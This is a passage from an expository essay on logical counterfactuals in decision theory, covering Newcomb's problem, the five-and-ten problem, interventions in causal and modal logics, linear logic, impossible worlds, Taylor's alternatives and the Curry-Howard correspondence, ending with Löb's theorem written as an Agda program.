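The logical decision theorist also compares two runs, but starts them at the top of the program, with the contract "returns 1" on the left and "returns 2" on the right. She can prove that the left total is $999,000 higher. She doesn't need a precondition about `opaque`, because the program computes a different value for it in each run. Both theorists' comparisons are valid, but they disagree about whether the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed across the runs.

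A twin network is also a pair of runs, with the precondition that the background inputs are equal. One can reason about such pairs in ordinary Hoare logic by renaming the variables in one copy of the program and running the two copies in sequence. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes a similar construction for ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. The construction joins a program to a renamed copy of itself and intervenes only in the copy. The probability of a counterfactual is then the probability of its consequent in the copy, given the evidence in the original.

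Computer security relies on comparisons between runs too. A program satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. Zhang and colleagues use this idea to explain d-separation, the path-blocking test that the do-calculus relies on. They wanted an account that didn't depend on probability, since causality makes sense in deterministic systems too. Their test for whether U and V are separated, given some variables Z that have to keep their values, goes like this:

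1. Start with a model in which every variable has a value, computed from its parents and its own background term.
2. Change U by changing the background terms of U or of variables upstream of it, using only paths that Z doesn't block.
3. If this changes any variable in Z, restore it by changing background terms upstream of that variable, again along unblocked paths. Repeat if a repair disturbs another variable in Z.
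4. Check whether V has changed.

U and V are semantically separated if V never changes, whatever functions the modeller attaches to the graph. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when U and V are d-separated. They checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The repairs explain why, in d-separation, learning a common effect can connect two unrelated causes. In the Newcomb graph, the prediction depends on F (the output of the agent's decision function) and on whether the predictor is right. Suppose F is "one" and the predictor is right, so she predicts "one". Changing F to "two" changes her prediction too. If we are holding the prediction at "one", we have to restore it, and one way is to make her wrong. F and her accuracy are therefore connected when we hold the prediction fixed, but not otherwise.

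The definition covers all functions that fit a graph, so it can't detect independences that hold only because one particular function is deterministic. The earlier example of a list of numbers and their mean therefore remains a problem. Zhang and colleagues also show how an experimenter could refute a graph. The graph is wrong if it separates U from V when nothing is held fixed, yet intervening only on U and what lies upstream of it changes V. Such a test would be useful for FDT's graphs, but no experiment can make a fixed algorithm return a different output on the same input.

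### Interventions as operators in a logic

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss logical decision theory. Two other recent systems that add interventions to a formal logic aren't about it either, but both have features that are relevant to it.

Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic*, want to prove that methods of statistical inference are correct for every causal graph that meets their conditions. They illustrate the need with a drug trial:

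| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 20 | 68 of 80 |
| Women | 55 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Everyone | 73 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The drug seems to help both men and women but to harm patients overall, because women took it more often and recovered less often. If gender is the only common cause of taking the drug and recovering, we can correct for it by averaging the recovery rates for men and women, weighted by their shares of the whole population, which are equal here. This gives a recovery rate of about 79% with the drug and 72.5% without it. Kawamoto and colleagues prove in their logic that this adjustment is correct, and they also derive the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus.

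Their language has two operators for interventions. An eager intervention is Pearl's do(X = x), which removes the arrows into X. A lazy intervention leaves X as it was but makes everything that depends on X use x instead, which removes the arrows out of X. They use lazy interventions to state when one can exchange an intervention for an observation.

The lazy version also suits a logical decision theorist because it lets her keep the theorem about what her algorithm returns while working out what would follow if it returned something else. If F is really 2, a lazy intervention that replaces F with 1 leaves F = 2 true, but the act and the prediction both use 1, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The contract has a similar effect, since callers of agent() use 1 while its body still returns 2. One of Kawamoto and colleagues' axioms guarantees that the eager and lazy interventions give the same probabilities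 for variables other than the one that changes.

Two features of the system limit this application. Kawamoto and colleagues derive the do-calculus rules only for cases where every value of the conditioning variables has nonzero probability. An agent that is certain of F's value can still use the intervention operators but can't replace do(F = 1) with an observation. The system also allows each function symbol to occur only once in a model, so that separate random draws have separate names. The Newcomb program calls agent() twice, so the logic doesn't apply until the modeller has identified the agent's copies and rewritten the program so that the act and the prediction both copy a single variable F.

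In *Causality and Decision-making*, Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025) are interested in failures of large computer systems. They describe a system as a set of components, each with a rule that determines its next behaviour from its current behaviour and that of certain other components. An intervention replaces the rules of one or more components, and the system then continues under the new rules. This is more general than setting a value, which can be done with a rule that always returns the same behaviour.

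Their main example is a web application with five parts, including a user database and a front end that visitors see. A database fault makes logins fail, and the front end shows an error. An operator has three possible repairs:

| Repair | Cost | Guarantees that the error stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the database | 10 | Yes |
| Have the front end serve saved pages | 5 | Yes |
| Have the profile service return old data | 2 | No |

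The operator should have the front end serve saved pages, because that is the cheaper of the two repairs that work. This is a decision problem, but she is outside the system and no component predicts what she will do, so she can compare repairs without supposing anything false about her own algorithm.

The logic of Chakraborty and colleagues also has a connective that splits a system into two parts, which may overlap in an interface. Outside the interface, a component responds only to components in its own part. This lets the operator check that a repair to one part doesn't disturb the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's copy of it could be in different parts. Replacing only the agent's rule would then leave the prediction unchanged, as a causal decision theorist expects. The modeller can also replace both rules in one intervention, which gives the logical decision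 theorist's answer. But she has to list both components herself.

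## Linear logic, impossible worlds and doing without logical counterfactuals

Causal models, circuits, edited programs and procedure contracts all accommodate a false supposition by removing or hiding something, such as an equation, a wire or a procedure's body. One could instead keep everything the agent knows and change the logic or the theory of what makes a counterfactual true. Or one could give up on logical counterfactuals and compare acts in another way. The decision theorist Jessica Taylor has tried a different logic and two ways of doing without logical counterfactuals.

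### Premises that an argument uses up

In ordinary logic, anyone who knows P and P → Q can infer Q and still has P for the next step. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s, treats premises as resources instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that it restricts two rules to specially marked formulas. These are contraction, which lets an argument use a premise twice, and weakening, which lets it leave a premise unused. Without them, each dollar buys one thing, and the argument has to account for every dollar. As Lincoln, Shankar and colleagues, in *Decision Problems for Propositional Linear Logic*, note, the logic also has finer versions of the usual connectives. The ones that matter here are:

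| Formula | What it means |
|---|---|
| A ⊸ B | One can use up A to get B |
| A ⊗ B | One has both A and B |
| A & B | One can have A or B, whichever one chooses, but not both |
| !A | One can use A any number of times, or not at all |
| 0 | A contradiction, from which anything follows |

Linear logic then represents a vending machine that sells a candy bar or a gumball for a dollar as $1 ⊸ (CandyBar & Gumball). The customer chooses which to buy, and the purchase uses up the dollar. This irreversibility attracted Taylor to linear logic, because taking a $10 bill likewise rules out taking the $5 bill.

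### The five-and-ten problem in linear logic

Taylor's model has four rules and a token called Start, which the agent holds before it acts. M is the agent's program, and Ret(M, x) means that M eventually returns x.

```
TakeFive    : Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive
TakeTen     : Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
MachineFive : ITookFive ⊸ Ret(M, "Five")
MachineTen  : ITookTen ⊸ Ret(M, "Ten")
```

The rules are permanent, but Start works only once. Facts about what the agent did and what M returns are ordinary facts, which the agent can copy or ignore. (One could merge the first two rules into one that uses & to offer the choice, but Taylor keeps them separate.)

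The agent looks for a proof from Start to End that yields as much money as possible, and then carries out its steps. It gets $10 by using TakeTen, and can then use MachineTen to derive that M returns "Ten". It could instead have built a proof with TakeFive and got $5. It can't use both rules, because each one uses up Start. The agent can therefore compare the two acts without supposing that M returns something it doesn't.

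This works only because the agent doesn't yet know what M returns. The last two rules lead only from the act to the program's output. If the agent could learn the output before acting, it could do the opposite and create a contradiction. Taylor points out that the model therefore fails if M has to answer within a fixed number of steps, since the agent could run M for that long and learn its output.

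Taylor also considers an agent that somehow becomes certain that M returns "Five". If it takes the ten, MachineTen implies that M returns "Ten", and from this contradiction the agent can prove that it gets $1,000,000. So restricting the reuse of premises doesn't prevent explosion. An agent that picks the act with the highest provable payoff would take the ten, so its certainty that M returns "Five" must have been mistaken. She says this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution to the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

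A commenter on Taylor's post had heard a more ambitious suggestion, that an agent might avoid misleading chains of self-reference if it could use the fact about its act only once. But the commenter thinks this would make Newcomb's problem harder, because the agent needs the fact that its program returns "one" both for the predictor's reasoning and for its own choice of box. Taylor's model avoids this problem by letting the agent reuse facts about M.

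She doesn't encode Newcomb's problem, but one can do so in the same style:

```
TakeOne     : Start ⊸ End ⊗ Box ⊗ ITookOne
TakeBoth    : Start ⊸ End ⊗ Box ⊗ $1000 ⊗ ITookBoth
MachineOne  : ITookOne ⊸ Ret(M, "one")
MachineBoth : ITookBoth ⊸ Ret(M, "both")
FullBox     : Box ⊗ Ret(M, "one") ⊸ $1000000
EmptyBox    : Box ⊗ Ret(M, "both") ⊸ $0
```

One-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Box has to be a token that can be used only once, because if the million followed from Ret(M, "one") alone, the agent could copy that fact and collect the million repeatedly. The modeller also has to write the last two rules, which make the contents of the box depend on M. Linear logic also allows a different pair in which the box is full whatever M returns.

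In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Chris Leong argues that avoiding spurious proofs is weak evidence for a formalism. He thinks such proofs arise only in systems that use logical implication as a substitute for counterfactuals, so almost any other system will avoid them by default. He would be more persuaded by a philosophical argument for the system than by a list of its good properties. The earlier cases support him. Circuits, edited programs and assignments all give $5 and $10 without difficulty, but their answers to Newcomb's problem depend on where one intervenes.

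Taylor replies that spurious proofs weren't the point, and that she put them in an appendix because some readers would ask. She wanted a precise framework in which an agent has choices and believes that its choices match the output of a particular program. In her view, this bears on the puzzle about free will and determinism. She adds that the five-and-ten problem also arises in evidential decision theory, where conditioning on an action with probability zero gives 0/0, and in causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist imagines a physically impossible event, which would distort the theorist's reasoning if a demon were waiting to destroy the universe whenever anything broke the laws of physics.

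Leong concedes that the problem is broader than he had realised, but he would say only that the agent models its situation as though it had free will. The agent need not believe that it does, just as someone who rounds numbers to simplify a calculation need not believe that they are whole.

### Dropping explosion

Linear logic keeps explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything. A more direct approach is to remove that rule. *Minimal intuitionistic logic as a setting for logical counterfactuals* proposes minimal logic, which is intuitionistic logic without explosion. The author thinks explosion doesn't fit with the other axioms, and observes that general-purpose programming languages such as Haskell seem to work without its counterpart. When a commenter asked whether the five-and-ten failure could still happen, the author adapted an existing proof of it to minimal logic and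 called the result the "5-equals-10 problem".

A short calculation shows why arithmetic makes explosion hard to avoid. Let A() be the number of dollars the agent takes, and suppose that it has proved that it takes 5:

```
1. A() = 5         proved
2. A() = 10        supposed
3. 5 = 10          from 1 and 2
4. 0 = 5           subtract 5 from both sides
5. 0 = 1           subtract 4, counting anything below 0 as 0
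6. 0 = 1000000     multiply both sides by 1000000
```

No step uses explosion, yet the agent can now prove that any two payoffs are equal. To avoid this, one would have to restrict arithmetic as well as logic, and decide which steps to give up. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty when they ask which laws of logic a program would break by returning something it doesn't return, and how that would affect other logical statements. They aren't sure the question is meaningful.

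### Worlds where logic fails

Philosophers who study counterpossibles often begin with what makes one true rather than with rules of proof. On Lewis's account, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates why this seems wrong with the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false, but both are true on Lewis's account. Some philosophers, called vacuists, accept this result. Timothy Williamson defends vacuism because it keeps the logic strong.

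Non-vacuists want some counterpossibles to be false. Daniel Nolan adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and looks at the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. He also requires every possible world to be closer to the actual world than any impossible one. This rule, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, leaves ordinary counterfactuals unaffected.

Huang and Wen sort the impossible worlds further. Their normal worlds obey classical logic but needn't respect the essential natures of things. Gold has atomic number 50 in some of them, and we can still reason about whether it would be a metal. Their anti-logical worlds don't obey logic at all. Each statement there is true or false by stipulation, so P can be true while "P or Q" is false. A selection function picks the worlds relevant to each supposition, and the counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in all of them.

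They don't discuss programs, but one can ask where a world would belong in which a program that returns "one" returns "two". If normal worlds need to respect only logic, it can be a normal world, but some truth about arithmetic or the program's text must then fail in it. If arithmetic counts as part of logic, it has to be anti-logical. Here are three anti-logical worlds for Newcomb's problem:

| World | Agent's run of A() | Predictor's run of A() | Opaque box | Winnings |
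|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "two" | "two" | Empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | "two" | "one" | Full | $1,001,000 |
| 3 | "two" | "two" | Full | $1,001,000 |

A selection function that picks only world 1 gives the logical decision theorist's answer, and one that picks only world 2 gives the causal decision theorist's. In world 3, the predictor foresees two-boxing and fills the box anyway. If the function picks all three worlds, no particular payoff follows. For a logically impossible supposition, Huang and Wen's basic system requires only that the supposition be true in every world the function picks. A stronger version also requires the function to pick at least one world, so that the counterfactual isn't trivially true. Neither requirement rules out any of these choices.

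The agent also can't always infer a conjunction from its parts. It may be true that the box would be empty, and true that she would take both boxes, but false that the box would be empty and she would take both. So although impossible worlds avoid triviality, they need a further rule for which logical facts stay fixed. In an FDT graph, the arrows serve as that rule.

Huang and Wen report another faithful translation that may achieve little. Rohan French proved that every theorem of the vacuist's logic becomes a theorem of the non-vacuist's if one adds to each counterfactual the condition that its antecedent is possible, so non-vacuists needn't give up those theorems. But when an agent asks about an act that it provably won't take, the added condition is false, and the translated counterfactual is therefore true whatever its consequent.

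Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT doesn't need a general theory of counterpossibles. An agent only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output. This may well be easier than explaining what would have happened if Hobbes had squared the circle, but worlds 1 and 2 differ on this very question about the predictor.

### Whether FDT needs the impossible

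Kocurek, who prefers causal decision theory, argues that counterpossibles are a less serious problem for FDT than both its supporters and its critics think. One reason is that "the agent's decision algorithm" has two readings. On the *de re* reading, it refers to the particular function that the agent actually uses. That function couldn't have returned anything else, so supposing that it had produces a counterpossible. On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase refers to whichever function she would be using, and no counterpossible arises because she could have used a different one.

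Kocurek thinks the second is enough for the verdicts that FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. In Death in Damascus, Death has a book, written in advance, listing where he will find the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and be up all night. If her algorithm had told her to flee, the book would have listed Aleppo, so she might as well stay.

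This works when the prediction is specifically about her. But it may fail for a copy in another room, which might well have kept using the old function. Schwarz's suggestion that she suppose herself to be a one-boxing kind of agent may fail there too.

Given some modest assumptions, the two readings agree for an agent who is certain that she would still use the same function even if it returned something else. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. Most people don't meet it, because they don't know which function they use. A person might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming convinced of one decision theory. It is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, the kind of agent FDT was designed for. Robustness also conflicts with Nolan's condition. If every possible world is closer than any impossible one, the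 closest worlds where her algorithm returns "two" are ones where she uses a different function. Robustness requires her to count impossible worlds where her own function returns "two" as closer than those.

For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek lists three families of theory. He describes them in general terms, but applied to a function that returns "one", they would work roughly like this:

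| Theory | What it does with "if the function had returned 'two'" | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Looks at the closest impossible worlds where it does | An ordering of the worlds |
| Grounding | Sets the function's output in a causal model that includes mathematical facts | The arrows |
| Counterconventional | Reinterprets the words so that the supposition is true | The reinterpretations that count as reasonable |

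The grounding approach is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's own. Kocurek is most hopeful about the counterconventional approach, which he developed partly with Ethan Jerzak. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, we interpret the symbols in some way that makes this true, then check whether the consequent is true on that interpretation. Kocurek and Jerzak showed that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, this gives the same logic as impossible worlds without requiring belief in such worlds.

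Kocurek also uses reinterpretation to answer Schwarz's worry about probabilities. If an agent supposes that A and not-A are both true, she seems to give each of them probability 1, but the probability of not-A should be 1 minus the probability of A. Kocurek replies that the agent's "not" may behave non-classically under a strange supposition, while the "not" that the theorist uses to state the laws of probability is always classical. With a separate symbol for each, the agent can give "A and not-A" probability 1 in her sense and probability 0 in the theorist's, so her probabilities stay coherent. This preserves the mathematics that FDT needs, but many different probability functions are coherent, and FDT recommends different acts depending on which one is used.

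The choice among reinterpretations matters in Newcomb's problem. If we make "A()" name a program that returns "two", this doesn't affect a predictor's own version of the program unless we reinterpret that version's name as well. Replacing an agent's definition has the same limitation. Kocurek says that what counts as a reasonable reinterpretation depends on context, so in a sense the problem remains. He doubts that any single ordering or graph would work in every case. Artificial agents might instead learn which orderings or graphs earn them the most in typical situations, though he would find a general explanation more satisfying. He concludes that the problem is solvable, but that the best solution is still an open question.

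### Supposing a different program

Taylor has argued that nobody should expect a full theory of logical counterfactuals, because reasoning about an incoherent world must eventually reach a contradiction. She uses a robot to explain where the demand for such a theory comes from. The robot learns that its source code is A, feels free to choose between X and Y, and does X. Later it runs A on the same observations, and A returns X. It still wants to say that it could have done Y, but if its code stays fixed, it has to imagine A returning Y.

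In her first alternative, policy-dependent source code, the robot's code depends on its policy. If the robot had done Y on seeing that its code was A, it would have had a different policy, and no single program can produce two policies. So it would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B. On this view, the robot's mistake was to change its act while keeping the observation that preceded it. The view requires giving up the usual assumption that what an agent has already seen can't depend on what it does later.

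The proposal deals with spurious proofs directly. A proof that A returns "ten" doesn't interfere with supposing that the agent takes the five, because in that case its code wouldn't have been A. Taylor therefore thinks the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

Demski objected that this only moves the contradictions further back, for example to how programmers wrote the code. Taylor accepts that a change of code implies a change in its history. An agent that sees B should expect to learn that the programmers wrote B, and something earlier must explain that too, such as different initial conditions or random events. But she thinks these changes can be consistent with each other, whereas it is contradictory for A to return Y.

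His other objection is that such worlds might be too different from the agent's own. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this history. The most plausible world that contains such a program may be an unusual one, where going right pays $100. The agent would then go right because of what happens in that unusual world.

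Demski develops this with a series of programs with exceptions. The Nth program goes right if it has played at least N rounds and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If rewards vary widely across the worlds that produce these programs, perhaps a tenth of the worlds look much better than the real one, so the agent is likely to find a better world by about N = 10. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, going right would mean that it is the program from that better world, so it goes right and never learns to go left consistently. Demski says he is guessing about how the agent would reason.

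Taylor answers that logical counterfactuals have an equally strange implication. If an agent designed to maximise some quantity goes right when left is plainly better, then either going right does maximise the quantity, the agent maximises something else, or it isn't a maximiser. She thinks the first possibility, which a logical counterfactual requires, is the hardest to imagine. She compares the case to the smoking lesion problem and expects her proposal to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat the sort of agent one is as following from one's choices. Demski finds the idea more plausible after this reply but still expects it to fail.

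Another commenter asked which program B is supposed to be, since many programs do Y. Taylor agreed that the theory doesn't determine this. A third commenter suggested a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation, as in a twin network. Taylor accepted this as one version of her view, but noted elsewhere that a troll could punish an agent for such special cases, much as in Troll Bridge.

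After working out the linear-logic model, she worried more that policy-dependent source code needs the environment to be a collection of deterministic universes rather than a single one. She has since said the proposal works less well than she thought when she wrote it.

### Deciding with conditionals alone

Taylor's second alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. There are only the agent's actual acts and observations. Before acting, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can still use conditionals of the form "if I do this, that will follow". It chooses the act with the best consequences it can derive. Once it knows what it did, the conditionals about other acts are vacuously true and no longer useful.

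Taylor works this out in *Subjective implication decision theory*. Her agent believes that it runs on a computer C, so C does whatever the agent does. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also believes that another computer starts in the same state as C and follows the same rules. The agent gets 10 if the other computer cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. It therefore believes that if it cooperates, both computers cooperate and it gets 10, and that if it defects, both defect and it gets 1, so it cooperates. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. Taylor considers her version clearer than intervening on a logical fact, because logic by itself includes no such operation.

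Taylor's agent does not always act as FDT recommends. She acknowledges that it would pay in XOR blackmail. She also discusses counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives the agent $1,000,000 if he predicted that it would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $499,995 on average. Once the agent has seen heads, it considers only that it would lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. Taylor suspects that the solution requires a different view of personal identity. In a later note, she adds that the theory is very similar to proof-based UDT, so it has the same trouble with spurious counterfactuals and can use the same chicken rule.

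A related proposal, *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, counts a logical counterfactual as valid for an agent exactly when it is consistent with what the agent currently knows or believes. This allows the five-and-ten agent to consider taking either bill until it has proved which one it takes. But the criterion only settles which suppositions are allowed, and the agent still has to work out what follows from them.

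Nonrealism also makes it hard to judge someone else's decision. A bystander with a faster computer may already know what the agent's program returns. Conditionals about the act the agent doesn't take are then vacuous for the bystander, who can't use them to say that the agent chose badly. Taylor originally saw this as nonrealism's main weakness, and preferred policy-dependent source code partly for that reason. The linear-logic model made her less worried, because it shows precisely how both acts can be open to an agent that hasn't yet used the fact about its own code. She moved back towards nonrealism, though without much confidence.

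Demski thinks nonrealists shouldn't rely on material conditionals, especially for policies. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1/2 chance of seeing a signal and, if it sees one, a 1/2 chance of pressing a button. Learning that "signal → press" is true excludes only the case where it sees the signal and doesn't press, which has probability 1/4, so the probability of a signal falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But adopting a rule for responding to a signal shouldn't make the signal less likely. Taylor replies that the agent should already have seen the signal when it considers what to do, in which case the problem disappears, but an updateless agent picks its policy before it sees anything.

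Demski would use conditional probabilities instead, and treat them as basic rather than as ratios of other probabilities. Outcomes can then have well-defined probabilities conditional on an act that itself has probability 0. He claims that an agent reasoning this way could avoid both the five-and-ten and Troll Bridge problems.

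## What the Curry-Howard correspondence does and does not guarantee

Some of the accounts so far evaluate an act by proving an implication, and others do it by editing a program. The Curry-Howard correspondence matches proofs with programs, which raises the question of whether the two kinds of account are equivalent. If programs are proofs, then asking what an edited program would return might already be asking what would follow if some logical fact were different.

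### Propositions as types

A type describes what kind of value a program produces, such as a number or a pair of numbers. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* traces the correspondence to Haskell Curry, who noticed in 1934 that one can read the type of a function from A to B as the proposition "A implies B". On this reading, a proposition is provable exactly when it is the type of some function. In 1969 William Howard extended the correspondence to "and" and "or". He also made explicit that simplifying a proof corresponds to running a program.

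| Logic | Programming |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Type |
| Proof of the proposition | Program of that type |
| A implies B | Function from A to B |
| A and B | Pair of an A and a B |
| A or B | An A or a B, with a label showing which |
| Falsehood | Empty type, which has no values |
| Simplifying a proof | Evaluating a program |

Wadler's main example proves that "B and A" implies "A and B". In the version below, each program is to the left of a colon and the proposition it proves is to the right. λz means "the function that takes z and returns what follows".

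```
1. z : B and A                                        assumed
2. second(z) : A                                      from 1
3. first(z) : B                                       from 1
4. (second(z), first(z)) : A and B                    from 2 and 3
5. λz. (second(z), first(z)) : (B and A) → (A and B)  from 1 to 4
```

The program corresponding to this proof swaps the two halves of a pair. Suppose y proves B and x proves A. Applying the program to (y, x) gives a roundabout proof of "A and B". Evaluation first substitutes (y, x) for z, which gives (second(y, x), first(y, x)), and then reduces this to (x, y), the direct proof.

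For a logic and a language that match in this way, any program that passes the type checker is a proof of its type, and remains one as it runs. The proof assistant Coq, which mathematicians have used to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, relies on this. The match is much closer than a conservative translation, which need only preserve what follows from what. But each match is between a particular logic and a particular language. Howard matched intuitionistic logic with a small language called the simply typed lambda calculus. Two decades later, Tim Griffin observed that classical logic needs a language with an extra operator that lets a program jump back to an earlier point in its run.

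### What an agent proves

Wadler doesn't discuss decision problems, and the applications to them below don't come from any published source unless the text names one.

Let Act be the type whose only values are "one" and "two". An agent in Newcomb's problem is then a program of type Act, so under the correspondence it is a proof of Act. Act is trivially true as a proposition because either value proves it. An agent that returned "two" instead of "one" would be a different proof of the same proposition, and no proposition would change from true to false.

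Different numbers can also be proofs of the same proposition. Alonzo Church represented the number n as a function that applies another function n times, so 3 is λf. λx. f(f(f(x))). Each of these numbers can have the type (A → A) → (A → A), which as a proposition means "if A implies A, then A implies A". Represented this way, the payoffs in the five-and-ten problem, 5 and 10, are two proofs of one tautology. Either is enough to show that the tautology is provable, but the agent has a reason to prefer 10.

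A logical decision theorist has to suppose the proposition A() = "two", which is not the type of A(). In his paper, Howard also proposed what programmers now call dependent types, which can mention particular values and programs. In a language with dependent types, A() = "two" is a type whose values are proofs that A() returns "two". If A() returns "one", this type is empty.

### Functions that nobody can run

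A function from P to Q turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If P is the empty type, there are no proofs to turn, so a function exists for every Q. Typed languages often include a rule for this, here called absurd, which accepts a value of the empty type and returns a value of any type one likes. Suppose that the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the ten, and that differ is a proof that "ten" and "five" are different:

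```
differ : ("ten" = "five") → Empty

f : (A() = "five") → (money = 5)
f = λp. absurd(differ(p))

g : (A() = "five") → (money = 1000000)
g = λp. absurd(differ(p))
```

The type checker accepts both functions, because A() evaluates to "ten" and so p would be a proof that "ten" = "five". The functions f and g have the same code, and neither can ever run, because nobody can supply p. A false antecedent therefore still implies everything. Switching from classical to intuitionistic logic doesn't help, because intuitionistic logic also has the rule of explosion.

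A function that takes an act, instead of a proof about A(), avoids this problem:

```
payoff = λa. 5 if a = "five" else 10
```

Both bills are legitimate inputs, so payoff("five") is 5 and payoff("ten") is 10. But somebody has to write this function, and in Newcomb's problem there is more than one way to do it. Let pay(p, a) be the winnings when the prediction is p and the act is a. The real program computes pay(A(), A()). To turn it into a function of the act, we replace some of the calls to A() with a variable, and there are four ways to choose which. For an agent that returns "two", the results are:

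| Function | Result for "one" | Result for "two" |
|---|---|---|
| λa. pay(A(), A()) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| λa. pay(A(), a) | $0 | $1,000 |
| λa. pay(a, A()) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| λa. pay(a, a) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

All four functions have the same type, from acts to money. They also agree in the last column, because replacing A() with a variable and then setting that variable to A()'s real output can't change the result. So the rule for evaluating functions guarantees the consistency rule, but it gives no reason to prefer the causal decision theorist's function, in the second row, to the logical decision theorist's, in the fourth.

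### Programs that never finish

Every program in the simply typed lambda calculus terminates, and Wadler explains that the consistency of the corresponding logic depends on this. Any proof of falsehood would simplify to a direct proof of falsehood, and none exists.

Most programming languages aren't like this. Purdue University's *Course Review* (2026), a set of slides for a graduate course on programming languages, adds an operator called fix, which lets a program refer to itself. One can then write a program that does nothing except call itself:

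```
def proof():
    return proof()
```

This program never returns a value, so no value it returns can have the wrong type. The type checker will accept it at any type, including the empty one. If we read the language as a logic, every proposition has a proof, including "two-boxing yields $1,001,000" and "two-boxing yields $0".

An infinite loop in Haskell can have any type, so removing explosion would not make the language a consistent logic. This matters because the proposal to use minimal logic for counterfactuals drew some support from the observation that Haskell seems to work without a counterpart of explosion.

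According to Wadler, using the lambda calculus to represent computation and using it to represent logic are in a sense mutually exclusive. A language that can express every possible computation also allows programs that never finish, and ruling those programs out makes some computations impossible to express. This is awkward for decision theory, where agents and predictors often simulate one another. For example, the agent that evaluates its options by overwriting only the second call in the Newcomb program keeps running itself through the first. This agent passes the type checker in a language with unrestricted recursion but isn't a valid proof, and it can't be written at all in a language whose programs all finish.

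### Equivalent propositions and missing steps

Logicians can usually replace a proposition with an equivalent one. Act is equivalent to "Act and Act", since we can turn any act a into the pair (a, a) and get an act back from any pair by taking its first element. But Act has two values and "Act and Act" has four. If a model of Newcomb's problem stores the prediction and the act as a pair, we can change one without the other, which we can't do if the model stores a single act for both. So the two propositions allow different interventions even though they are interchangeable in a proof.

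Programs can also differ in this way when they have the same type and return the same value. The two circuits with equal tables, in which z copies either x or y, are an example. Here they are as programs that return the pair (y, z):

```
circuit 1:   (λy. (y, x)) x
circuit 2:   (λy. (y, y)) x
```

Both evaluate to (x, x). To set y to 0, we replace the x at the end of each line with 0. Circuit 1 then returns (0, x) and circuit 2 returns (0, 0). Read as a proof, each line makes an unnecessary detour through y, and simplifying the proof removes that detour. The simplified program has no separate y to intervene on.

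This is why an intervention isn't an ordinary function in such a language. Circuits 1 and 2 both have the value (x, x), so a function that receives only that value can't return (0, x) for one circuit and (0, 0) for the other. Somebody has to edit the program's text from outside the language. Alternatively, if the language has a type for source code, an intervention can be a function that takes one piece of code and returns another, but whoever writes that function still has to decide which part of the code to change.

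### Evidence and causes

A function turns an input into an output, so one might read the arrow in its type as a causal arrow. But the inputs and outputs in question are proofs, and an implication can run from effect to cause. With a perfect predictor, there are functions in both directions:

```
forward  : (A() = "one") → (box = full)
backward : (box = full) → (A() = "one")
```

The order in which a computer carries out a program's steps isn't causal either. In the swapping program, after (y, x) has replaced z, the computer can work out either half of the new pair first and get the same answer. The order has causal meaning only if it matches the order of events in the situation, as it does in the Newcomb program, where the programmer put the prediction before the act.

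### Löb's theorem as a program

Researchers in agent foundations have nevertheless made good use of the correspondence. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) proves several versions of the theorem in Agda, a programming language whose type checker also checks proofs. According to the code repository *lob*, Gross started work on one version with Fallenstein's help at a 2015 workshop on decision theory run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

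Gross and colleagues describe a small language inside Agda. They interpret □X, "X is provable", as the type of source code for programs of type X. A function from □X to X takes such code and produces a value of type X, so it has the type of an interpreter. Löb's theorem then means that, given a program of type □X → X in the small language, one can build a program of type X.

The construction uses a quine to define a type H that is equivalent to □H → X. It then goes like this:

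```
1. step : □H → □X         takes code c for a program of type H and
                          writes code that applies that program to c
2. h = λc. f(step(c))     has type □H → X, so it also has type H
3. h(code of h) : X
```

These are the same steps as in the proof of Löb's theorem that uses the rules for □. The last three lines of that proof, L, □L and P, correspond to h, the code of h, and the result of applying h to that code.

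Without the □, H would be equivalent to H → X. The sentence would then be "if this sentence is true, then X", which seems to prove any X. Gross and colleagues show what goes wrong by writing a program that tries to construct this type. The program has to evaluate its own code, which requires evaluating that code again, and so on forever. The □ prevents this loop by quoting H.

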